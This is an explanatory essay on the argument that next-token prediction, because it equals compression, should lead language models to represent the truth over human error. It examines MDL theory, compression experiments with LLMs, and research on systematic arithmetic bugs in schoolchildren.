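# Is the truth cheaper to encode than human error? The compression argument about language models

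## The argument and how its bits are counted

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of mostly human writing. They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens people wrote receive higher probabilities. At this stage nobody marks which sentences are true. The corpus contains many mistakes, from arithmetic slips to folk medicine, so one might expect the model to be about as reliable as its average source.

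The compression argument gives a reason to expect better. Predicting text well turns out to be the same task as compressing it, and the shortest way to write down a corpus full of mistakes may be to write down once how the world really is and then add a short account of how people go wrong. If that is right, a system under pressure to compress should pick up the truth as a by-product. Here are the premises, with what each one needs before it can carry weight:

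1. Predicting text well is the same task as compressing it. Information theory supplies the proof.
2. The world causes human text, and so do people's mistakes about the world. The argument needs those mistakes to be departures from the truth, which someone who knew the truth could describe briefly. A falsehood that stands alone, with no connection to the fact it displaces, is no help.
3. One world model plus some error processes is shorter than a catalogue of errors. A world model is the part of a description that represents how things are, as distinct from what people write about them. An error process is a rule that turns a right answer into a particular kind of wrong one, such as forgetting to carry in addition. A catalogue of errors stores each false statement separately. Most of the disagreement falls here. To settle it one has to price the errors that many people share, the false theories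 that hang together, and the source labels, meaning the information about which kind of writer, accurate or mistaken, produced a statement. The true model also has to help prediction often enough to repay its own length.
4. Training favours short descriptions. This is an empirical claim about a particular procedure, and it needs evidence from real networks, since a short description can exist without training ever finding it.
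5. So the model comes to represent the truth. Anyone who wants truthful answers needs one more step, because a model can represent a fact and still write the popular error when a question calls it up.

### Prediction as a count of bits

The argument is stated in terms of code length, the number of bits needed to write down data under a given model. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, 1/4 takes two, 1/1024 takes ten, and 1 takes none. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016) gives the example of Morse code, in which the shortest symbol, a single dot, stands for e, the most frequent letter in English. Log loss, the training objective of language models, is the average code length per token. When training lowers log loss from 3 bits to 2, the code for a million-token corpus becomes a million bits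 shorter.

Arithmetic coding turns these notional bit counts into an actual file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four letters AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model in the example gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. It divides that part among the possible second letters, and I, with probability 0.6 after an A, gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. The coder treats X and the final I the same way, then writes a binary fraction long enough to identify the remaining interval, which takes seven bits in this example. The width of that interval is the product of all the letters' probabilities, so the file's length is the sum of −log₂ p over the letters, to within about a bit for the whole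 message. The receiver runs the same model and repeats the divisions to recover the letters. A better predictor leaves a wider interval and so produces a shorter file, which is why Delétang and colleagues say that ordinary language-model training already has a maximum-compression objective.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits log loss into two quantities: the entropy of the source, which is randomness that no model can remove, and redundancy, the extra bits that result from any mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the source. Training can reduce only the redundancy, so log loss can't fall below the entropy. Because the source here is human writing, a model with no redundancy would give a popular mistake exactly the probability with which people make it in that context. Log loss alone therefore does not penalize falsehood.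 Any tendency toward the truth has to come from something else, and the compression argument attributes it to the number of bits needed to encode the model.

### The cost of the model

The receiver cannot decode the file without the model, so a full count has to include it. A two-part code consists of the model followed by the data encoded with that model, and its length is L(model) + L(data given model). The model can account for most of this length. When Delétang and colleagues included the 7 billion parameters of Llama 2 in the count, the compressed size of a gigabyte of Wikipedia rose from 9% of the original size to fourteen times the original size.

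Prequential coding is a more lenient way to count the bits. The sender and receiver train the same model from the same starting point as the tokens arrive, so they never need to transmit the parameters. The total is the length of the training script plus the accumulated log loss. A very large network can therefore still give a short description if it learns quickly.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between the length of the model and the length of the encoded data. The data are 10,000 written answers to addition problems, each answer a whole number from 1 to 200. In 500 of them the writer forgot to carry, and the rest are right. The model lengths below are arbitrary, but the data lengths follow from the −log₂ p rule.

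| Description of the answers | Model (bits) | Data given model (bits) | Total (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No arithmetic, all 200 numbers equally likely | about 0 | 76,400 | 76,400 |
| Addition, with each wrong answer spelled out | 500 | 6,700 | 7,200 |
| Addition plus a dropped-carry process | 600 | 2,900 | 3,500 |

A model that can add assigns 95% probability to the correct sum, so a right answer takes 0.07 bits to encode. If it spreads the other 5% over the 199 remaining numbers, each wrong answer takes about 12 bits, which amounts to listing the errors one by one. If it puts that 5% on the result of dropping the carry, a wrong answer takes 4.3 bits. Describing this mistake adds a hundred bits to the model and saves 3,800 bits of data. This case is the most favourable for the compression argument because the truth and the mistake both have short descriptions, and both recur often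 enough to save more bits than those descriptions take.

Kolmogorov complexity takes the same idea to its limit. K(X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs X on some fixed general-purpose computer. Any model gives an upper bound on it, which Pan and colleagues write as K(X) ≤ K(M) + L_M(X) + O(1). Here K(M) is the length of the model, L_M(X) is the length of the data under the model, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with the data. No algorithm can compute K in general, so it serves as an ideal. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a related ideal, a predictor that mixes the forecasts of all possible programs and gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The mixture needs at most n more bits to encode the corpus than any single n-bit program does, however long the corpus is. If a 10,000-bit program predicts the corpus very well, the mixture's encoding is at most 10,000 bits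 longer than that program's.

For errors, the most important quantity is conditional complexity, K(x given y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read y. A long table of sums with the carries dropped looks complicated on its own, but a program that can read the correct sums can produce it in a line or two of code. In this notation, the compression argument is that K(errors given truth) is small.

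Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved that K(x) + K(y given x) equals K(y) + K(x given y), up to a small logarithmic term. For one fact and its matching error, writing down the error first and then the repair therefore takes about as many bits as writing down the truth first and then the mistake. Starting with the truth gives a shorter code only if the truth also helps to predict other things.

Nobody can compute K, so practical work uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Researchers fix a set of candidate models and choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code, or the shortest equivalent code, such as the prequential code.

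### Who has argued this way

No canonical statement of the whole argument is easy to find. The pieces come from people who were mostly arguing about something else.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, did much to popularize the link between compression and understanding. In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he asked why a system that learns without labels should learn anything useful. *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* includes a machine-made transcript of the talk. He answered that a good enough compressor, given two files X and Y together, will use patterns in X to shorten Y. The bits it saves over compressing them separately measure the structure the files share. The ideal is K(Y given X). Sutskever proposed that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters step by step, amounts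 to a search over small programs, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

He said that the argument still involves a good deal of hand-waving, and that one can explain what OpenAI's GPT models do without mentioning compression, as learning which text tends to follow which on the internet. As a more direct check, he cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a network learned only to predict the next pixel of an image. A simple classifier could then sort pictures using the network's internal features, and it sorted them better as pixel prediction improved. This is evidence that prediction uncovers structure, but he did not discuss truth or error in the talk.

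In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether a system trained to predict people could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He added that one could then ask a good enough predictor what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. But when he described that reality, he listed people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. This supports a model of writers at least as directly as a model of what they write about, and a writer's misconceptions help produce the writer's tokens. In a later interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is in tension with the idea that training has already found the shortest account of the data.

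The argument that truth compresses better than error depends on facts being connected through cause and effect. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes this property, though the essay is about deliberate lying and doesn't discuss code length. A geologist may be able to tell from a pebble that it was never on the beach its owner names. A man who invents a business trip must next invent a secret client, and then a reason why nobody can ring his boss. In the same way, a true model helps encode many statements at once, while a false one saves bits on the statements that repeat it but uses extra bits wherever the rest of the corpus disagrees.

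Yudkowsky himself limited the claim, saying that some connections are much stronger than others and that plenty of lies never come to light. A commenter went further, observing that electromagnetic forces are so much stronger than gravity inside a pebble that practically the same pebble could exist under a different law of gravity. The objection also applies to text, where a falsehood with few connections to other facts contradicts little and so takes few extra bits to encode.

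The most explicit claim about errors appears in a mailing-list post, James Bowery's *The Science of Algorithmic Bias vs the Industry of "Algorithmic Bias"* (2022), written for followers of a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. (The organisers say in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ that they run it because compression ratios can serve as measures of intelligence.) Most of the post is polemic, but it includes a worked example. Suppose one body of work repeatedly gives the boiling point of water as 99°C and another gives it as 100°C. A short description stores one figure and applies a one-degree correction to the other group. Adding a degree takes as many bits as subtracting one, so the choice of figure depends on the number of reports in each group. With 2¹² reports of 99 and 2⁹ of 100, counting the corrections takes 12 bits if the description stores 100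 as the true figure and only 9 if it stores 99, so the shorter code treats the reports of 100 as biased. Identifying which reports need the correction takes far more bits than counting them, but the same number whichever figure is stored.

Bowery then considers data from the rest of science. If researchers commonly measure other quantities at sea level, where pressure is standard, storing 100°C may save bits elsewhere, and saving three bits is enough to change which value the method selects. So on his account, the method selects the more frequent report, even if it is false, unless evidence from other fields outweighs the repetition. He also doubts that large language models put the method into practice. He calls them the antithesis of the prize, because their makers boast of size while Solomonoff's result favours the smallest description that fits. So although Bowery comes closest to stating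 the argument in full, he rejects its premise that training favours short descriptions in the case of these models.

### The rebuttal, and what MDL means by a true model

People repeat popular misconceptions in much the same words, and many misconceptions have a structure of their own, so these errors are not random. A model can store such a belief once, in few bits, and save bits every time somebody states it, just as it would with a fact. Compression therefore favours keeping both the fact and the misconception, and it doesn't help the model produce the fact when a question resembles the contexts in which people write the misconception.

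Such an answer is an imitative falsehood, which a model gives because false answers of that kind are likely given its training text. It differs from a failure of learning, since a model that predicts the corpus better can be more likely to give it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) notes that models reproduce common human falsehoods on the question set TruthfulQA, and takes this as consistent with an objective that has no built-in bias toward truth.

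Krestnikov also puts the rebuttal into MDL terms. The argument assumes a corpus in which every problem appears with a correct answer, generated by a theory T₁, and a wrong answer, generated by T₂. A learner that minimises L(model) + L(data given model) has to encode both sets of answers. If the wrong answers are random, K(T₂) is far larger than K(T₁), and the learner must memorise a separate wrong answer for every problem. If one consistent false rule produces them all, K(T₂) is about equal to K(T₁), and code length offers no basis for preferring either theory. Similarly, in the addition example, the description with both rules still comes to 3,500 bits if 9,500 writers drop the carry and 500 get the sum right. Krestnikov uses this reasoning to motivate experiments and does not claim to have measured compression acting as the mechanism.

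None of this would trouble MDL's developers, because they never claimed that the shortest description would be true. Rissanen thought the purpose of modelling was to extract regularities from data, and he rejected the assumption that the data come from some true distribution. Peter Grünwald, who wrote the standard textbook on MDL (2007), considers it a strength of the method that it makes sense whether or not any candidate model is true. He defends the preference for simplicity as a good strategy for learning from limited data, even if the world is complicated.

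Some theorems show that MDL finds the true model, given enough data and a set of candidates that includes it. In those theorems, "true" refers to the process that generated the data. For a corpus, that process is people writing, mistakes included, so a model could be true in this sense and still give a high probability to the sentence that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Information about the world, which is one of several causes of the text, offsets the bits needed to encode it only as far as it helps predict what people wrote, including their wrong answers.

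## What compression research shows about language models

Log loss and code length are provably equal, so that equality needs no experimental confirmation. Experiments can show how short the codes get in practice and whether models with shorter codes are also better at other tasks. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, did the most to measure this. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones they tested, and later work has qualified the findings of both.

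### Compression rates with and without the parameters

Delétang and colleagues used already trained language models with an arithmetic coder to compress three one-gigabyte files: English Wikipedia, greyscale patches cut from photographs, and speech from audiobooks. The models, mainly Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, received 2,048 bytes at a time and processed each piece independently. The team also trained small networks from scratch on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size, so lower is better. LZMA2 and gzip are general-purpose compressors, PNG is for images and FLAC is for sound.

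| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, parameters counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
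| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Although trained on text, Chinchilla compressed the photographs better than PNG and the speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives lower rates than its table, 43.4% for the photographs and 16.4% for the speech.) Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model adjusts its predictions to patterns in the bytes it has already received, so compression improves as it works through each piece. The small network compressed Wikipedia well but doubled the size of the photographs.

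The image and audio results may not be robust. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 open models and reported that all of them failed to compress images and sound supplied as raw bytes. Some of the difference may arise because they converted their audio to FLAC, which is already compressed.

Their results on text are more relevant here. The researchers compressed Wikipedia articles and BBC news from each month between 2017 and 2023. The original LLaMA's compression worsened quickly after 2020, about when most of its training data ends. Llama 2's compression of news held steady until its training cutoff in September 2022, then worsened sharply. A model that had learned only grammar and style would be unlikely to show such a break, so part of the saving comes from details the model learned, such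 as names and events, and perhaps from passages it memorised word for word.

The large models do very badly in the last column of the table, which counts their parameters as part of the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's parameters add 140 gigabytes to an 83-megabyte file. Ordinary compressors hardly help. Gzip shrank the parameters of one small network only to 92% of their original size. But the test used only a gigabyte of data, and the parameters stay the same size while the savings grow with the data. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla with its parameters would beat LZMA2 on anything much longer than a terabyte of similar text.

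The relevant file for the compression argument is the training corpus. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, put the most efficient ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that means 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 terabytes if a token averages four bytes. If the Wikipedia rates held for the whole corpus, which is a generous assumption, the two-part code would take about 600 gigabytes, including the parameters, against roughly 1,300 for LZMA2. With that much data, even a very large model can save more space than its parameters take up.

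Smaller models can save more space than their parameters take up, even on much less data. Delétang and colleagues found a best model size for each file size, beyond which extra parameters took up more space than they saved. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, a 2024 follow-up, networks with only millions of parameters beat gzip, PNG and FLAC with the parameters counted. The best one compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. These networks transferred poorly to kinds of data absent from their training, which fits the idea that the larger models' success on photographs depends on in-context learning.

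### Shorter codes and better test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better also score better on benchmarks. They measured how well 31 public models compressed three corpora of around 100 million characters each: general web pages, Python code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it, and limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context. They measured compression in bits per character because different models split text into different tokens. They also ran the models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

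The correlation between average score and average bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95. It was much weaker when the team paired a corpus with a mismatched test, such as web pages with mathematics problems. The team left three models out of the mathematics fit because they appeared to have been trained on the test material.

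Some of these results bear on truth. Models that encode web text in fewer bits also tend to answer more questions correctly on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and this correlation (−0.951) was one of the strongest. The test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, is even closer to the compression argument. Huang and colleagues showed the model each question without the options and took the option to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer. A high score therefore means that the true answer usually has a shorter code than the false ones.

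But the 12 benchmarks don't include TruthfulQA or any other test that concentrates on questions where people commonly believe something false. On most trivia, the people who write down an answer presumably get it right, so a model can answer correctly by predicting what they would write. The correlation therefore provides little evidence about questions where the common answer is wrong, which are the cases the compression argument depends on.

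Later work supports a strong relation between compression and ability but suggests it may not be linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation on the original three Python benchmarks. After adding more languages and tasks, and briefly training every model to answer in the required format, they found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. This means that equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by a roughly constant factor. They suspect that Huang and colleagues found a linear relation because they saw only a short section of this curve, which looks nearly straight.

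Larger models compress better and also pass more tests, so a correlation between compression and ability across models can't show that compression itself produces the ability. In *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a power law in the number of parameters accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression among 80 models, with smaller gains as models grow. *Compression Hacking* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.935 between its baseline compression metric and model size, and its refined metrics follow ability more closely than the baseline does.

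### What makes model bits costly?

Log loss counts only the bits needed to encode the data, not the bits needed to describe the network. Storing a million separate writing errors would therefore improve a network's loss if it reduced the data bits even slightly.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, replaced the labels in MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with random ones. With ordinary training, a small network memorised the random labels. They then trained it on a variational objective, which adds the bits needed to describe the weights to the bits needed for the labels. Memorising the labels no longer reduced the total, and the network ended up with no information in its weights and produced random guesses. Developers do not normally include a term for weight bits when training language models. If training nevertheless favours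 short descriptions, something else must penalise model bits, and there are three main candidates.

A network of fixed size can store only a limited number of bits, which researchers have measured per parameter. Once it is full, storing one thing means losing another. This limit matters in practice for language models. Finzi and colleagues give a typical loss of around 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that leaves 58 bits of unpredicted text for every parameter, which usually occupies only 16 bits. The model cannot memorise the whole corpus, so training has to be selective.

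Limited capacity constrains a network only when space runs short, and a developer can always build a bigger network. The limit also doesn't favour truth as such, since a popular misconception can also save many bits when encoding the data, relative to the capacity it uses.

A model can also avoid storing information that appears in its context. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained networks of up to 750 million parameters on long books with different context lengths. Scores on questions answered without any supporting text peaked at training contexts of around 2,000 tokens and declined at longer ones. They prove that a longer context can never raise the minimum amount of information that the weights need for a given level of performance, and may lower it. Storing knowledge in the weights therefore helps compression only if it saves bits beyond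 what the surrounding passage already saves.

The prequential code leaves out the parameters, but learning them still makes the code longer, because an untrained model predicts badly and so needs more bits to encode the early data.

Suppose eight writers name the capital of Australia, choosing from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and all eight write Canberra. The learner starts with a count of one for each city, so it gives a city the probability (times written + 1) / (answers so far + 4).

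| Answer | Probability given to Canberra | Bits | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2nd | 2/5 | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| 3rd | 3/6 | 1.00 | 4.32 |
| 4th | 4/7 | 0.81 | 5.13 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 | 5.81 |
| 6th | 6/9 | 0.58 | 6.39 |
| 7th | 7/10 | 0.51 | 6.91 |
| 8th | 8/11 | 0.46 | 7.37 |

A code that treats the four cities as equally likely throughout takes 16 bits. The finished learner gives Canberra a probability of 9/12, and a code that used this probability from the start would take 3.32 bits for all eight answers. The difference between the learner's 7.37 bits and 3.32, about 4 bits, is the regret, an estimate of how much information the learner took in. In a training run, the regret is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss.

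If all eight writers had put Sydney, every number in the table would be the same. If two writers had named each city, the code would have taken 18.7 bits, more than the 16 bits that guessing takes, because the learner keeps adjusting to patterns that aren't there.

Blier and Ollivier applied this count to real networks. They counted the bits needed to send the labels of a set of images to someone who already has the images, including the bits needed to encode the model.

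| Way of encoding the labels | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The same kind of network can therefore seem to need a very long or a very short description, depending on how one counts. The prequential figures show that a short description exists, since the receiver can recover the labels from 4.10 kilobits and the training procedure. The method works poorly at first, when the network has seen few examples. One large network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for its bad start. Blier and Ollivier prove that almost every set of random labels needs practically the full number of bits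 under any code, so errors that were truly random would need just as many.

*Know Your Limits* (2025) reports a comparable result for text, which is very different from image labels. The best transformer-based compressors reach 0.85 bits per byte on Wikipedia, against 2.58 for gzip. The paper credits the programmer Fabrice Bellard, whose compressors Delétang and colleagues list among those that train only on the file they are compressing. On that basis, the 0.85 figure already includes the bits needed for learning. That is 10.6% of the original size, close to Chinchilla's 8.3%, which does not account for its training.

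It is less certain how well the regret measures the length of the model. A prequential code encodes only data, not parameters, so *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea that the code contains the model a heuristic. The paper proves a version of this idea for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. It shows that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters, under the distribution that the training procedure produces. The proof does not cover a language model that still loses 2 nats per token, because that is far from a perfect fit, and the paper's experiments are on images. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same area under the loss curve and calls the resulting estimate crude.

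Finzi and colleagues used a prequential bound to estimate the information in Pythia, a family of open language models. The estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the estimate per parameter was lower for larger models. For a billion parameters, their fit gives about 19 billion bits, while storing the model at 4 bits per parameter takes 4 billion. The prequential bound becomes the smaller of the two only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. They also concede that a loss curve can show that a model is simple without explaining why.

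Gradient descent does not minimise the prequential total, the number of bits needed to encode all the training data when each batch is encoded before the model trains on it. This matters for the compression argument. Each step lowers the loss on the current batch but cannot reduce the bits already used for earlier batches. Developers tend to lower the total when they choose designs that learn faster, but they make those choices between training runs.

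Under the prequential count, however, a catalogue of isolated errors saves no bits. When a model goes through its corpus only once, it encodes each isolated slip once, at full length. Storing the slip afterwards doesn't help because it never comes up again, so no penalty on the catalogue is needed. Learning an error process such as the dropped carry does save bits on later text, and so does learning a recurring misconception.

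**A preference for simple functions.** The last candidate is that networks and their training procedure learn simple functions more readily than complicated ones, even without an added penalty for complexity. This would work like Solomonoff's weighting, which favors shorter programs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) studies this preference with the prequential split, counting the excess loss during training as model bits and the final loss as data bits.

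Ordinary training's preference for simplicity can't be absolute, because it memorised random labels. The preference also need not match Kolmogorov complexity, since what is simple for a network depends on its architecture. The nearest thing to an explicit penalty on complexity in ordinary training is weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and which Blier and Ollivier liken to a prior on the weights. But their results suggest that an explicit penalty isn't the main reason networks compress well. The variational method, which was built to minimise description length, gave codes two to five times as long as ordinary training with prequential coding. Whatever makes networks compress well was mostly present in ordinary training already, and whether it amounts to a search for short programs is an empirical question.

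### What the equivalence establishes

A better language model gives a shorter code for the text. With the prequential count, this holds even when the code length includes the information the model had to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which builds a measure of learning on the same code, specifies that it measures predictive compression, not semantic information. The four bits of regret in the Australian example could reflect knowledge of a capital or a popular mistake about one. The codes are also lossless, so if a writer put Sydney instead of Canberra, the decoder has to return Sydney.

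## Errors as departures from the truth, and falsehoods that stand alone

The compression argument depends on how many bits it takes to encode a mistake once the truth has been encoded. Some mistakes take very few. The clearest cases come from school arithmetic, because the truth there is a short rule and psychologists have spent decades recording how pupils depart from it.

There are 8,100 ways to add two numbers from 10 to 99, counting 27 + 15 and 15 + 27 separately. The answers run from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possible sums, and specifying one takes about 7.5 bits. A table of all the answers therefore takes about 60,600 bits. A program for column addition that produces the same table might be 500 bits long, depending on the programming language.

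Suppose a pupil adds each column correctly but never carries from the ones column, so she writes 27 + 15 = 32. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 require a carry, so she gets 45% of the table wrong, or 3,645 answers. Listing those answers takes about 27,000 bits, and marking which problems they belong to takes another 8,000. But anyone who has the program for addition can produce all her answers by deleting one step, and the instruction to delete it takes a few dozen bits at most.

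Real pupils are less regular. If she forgot the carry on a random half of the problems that need one, the code would also have to record, for each of the 3,645 problems, whether she forgot it. At one bit per problem, the description of her errors grows from a few dozen bits to nearly 3,700. A plain list of those errors would still take about 20,000. (In a corpus with many writers, the code must also record which of them make the mistake, and that is a separate cost.)

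### How much of pupils' arithmetic the bugs explained

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, began to treat children's wrong answers as the output of slightly faulty programs. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) described a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his mistakes were random. Given 27,493 + 1,509, he wrote 28,991. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried instead of the units digit, so 3 + 9 gave him 1. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6, although his multiplication had other faults, the worst being that it imitated his method for addition. In the researchers' experience, pupils were remarkably good at following procedures but often followed the wrong ones.

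Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, developed this into a general method for explaining pupils' mistakes. Their system, BUGGY, represents a pupil's errors as small changes, or bugs, in a model of the correct skill. Burton then wrote Debuggy, which searches for a combination of bugs that reproduces a pupil's answers to a whole test. A bug predicts both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits the pupil will write, so it is unlikely to fit a whole test by luck.

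The best count is in VanLehn's *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983). He ran Debuggy on 1,147 subtraction tests taken by American schoolchildren. The table combines his two groups of tests.

| Debuggy's diagnosis | Tests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 112 | 10% |
| Slips only | 239 | 21% |
| One or more bugs, perhaps with slips as well | 375 | 33% |
| No diagnosis | 421 | 37% |

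A slip is a careless error such as 7 − 3 = 5, which people make even when they know the right method. Among tests with errors, bugs account for 36% and slips alone for 23%. Debuggy could not diagnose the other 41%. VanLehn blames most of these failures on pupils who made so many slips that the program could not find the underlying pattern. When he went through 134 of the tests by hand, the unexplained share fell from a third to 8%. He still used Debuggy's verdicts as his official count, because his wish to confirm a theory could have biased his own. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; this is John Burton, not the co-author of BUGGY) puts the failure rate of such systems at about half of the children they analysed.

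The mix of errors also changes with age. Bugs affected more than half of the pupils early in third grade but only about a quarter late in the year, as slips replaced them. Most text in a language model's corpus presumably comes from people well past third grade, so its arithmetic errors may include fewer bugs than the errors in these tests and more slips, which are the hardest errors to compress.

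The 375 tests that Debuggy successfully diagnosed showed 76 different bugs. Picking one bug from a list of 76 takes 6.2 bits, while spelling out a single three-digit answer takes about 10, so naming a bug shortens the encoding even if it explains only one wrong answer. The most common bug was the whole diagnosis for 103 tests. It subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so that 306 − 138 gives 232. But there were 134 different combinations of bugs, and 99 of them appeared only once.

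Bugs were also less stable than one would expect of a faulty program. VanLehn gave 67 pupils two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Only three kept the same bugs and varied just in their slips. Another 12 got stuck at the same kind of step on both days but found different ways around it.

### Compressing the list of bugs

A list of bugs is a catalogue of errors, one level up from a list of wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged this when they called their own collection "an extensional, ad hoc theory of bugs". If errors are departures from the truth, it should be possible to replace the list with a few principles that generate it. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) tried to find such principles.

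They start from the rules for correct subtraction and delete one, to represent something the pupil never learned or has forgotten. Eventually the remaining rules call for an action the pupil can't perform, which they call an impasse, and the pupil improvises a repair. Suppose the missing rule says when to borrow. In the ones column of 306 − 138, the pupil has to take 8 from 6. He might skip the column, give up on the problem, swap the two digits, or reason that taking eight apples from six leaves none and write 0. Each choice leads to a different wrong procedure, and swapping the digits gives the most common bug in the data. The theory also includes critics, which reject repairs whose results look wrong to the pupil, such as a blank in the middle of an answer.

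The theory generated 33 procedures. One was correct subtraction, 21 were bugs that pupils had shown, 10 were bugs that nobody had yet seen, and one was so absurd that experts thought no pupil would ever follow it. Only 16 were known bugs when Brown and VanLehn first checked the list in September 1979, so several predictions came true within three months. That is good evidence that the principles describe something real, but the theory accounted for fewer than a quarter of the 89 bugs the researchers had observed by then.

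VanLehn's 1983 theory did better. His program, Sierra, learns subtraction from a series of worked examples like those in a textbook, and it applies repairs when it gets stuck. It generated 25 of the 76 bugs in his data. It also generated six that he and two other analysts had missed, which turned up when they reran the pupils' tests through Debuggy. One of the bugs it generated shows how errors can arise from correct teaching. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so that 365 − 109 gives 166. Textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost. Borrowing from the next column and borrowing from the leftmost column therefore both fit every example the pupils had seen, and these pupils settled on the wrong rule.

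The theory did not explain two thirds of the observed bugs. VanLehn could have covered any of them by adding a rule that produces it, but he argued that this would only restate the data. It would not shorten the description either, because a rule that generates just one bug takes about as many bits to encode as the bug itself. The shortest description of subtraction available in 1983 therefore had three parts: a correct procedure or the lessons that teach it, some general principles that generate errors, and a list of the bugs those principles did not explain.

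This research is partly circular, because Brown and his colleagues defined a bug as a small change to the correct procedure, so every error they could diagnose was by definition a departure from the truth. An answer can also fit more than one bug. A pupil who writes 62 − 37 = 35 may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, or may have borrowed ten for the ones column without taking it from the tens. The problem 61 − 37 would separate them, since the first bug gives 36 and the second 34. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) deals with this kind of ambiguity in algebra by choosing a follow-up question that separates the candidate rules, but warns that even a rule that passes may not reflect how the pupil reasoned. This matters less for compression, which needs only a short rule that reproduces the answers.

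Researchers have since written down many more such rules. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 misconceptions from the education literature into short programs, each paired with a program for the correct method. One of them treats √(a² + b²) as a + b. A pupil who does this evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 as 13, and believes that someone who walks 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north ends up 11 blocks from the start. The programs can generate wrong answers to more than a million problems. *MalruleLib* also records how common the misconceptions are, but it includes only systematic mistakes that other researchers had documented, so it leaves out slips.

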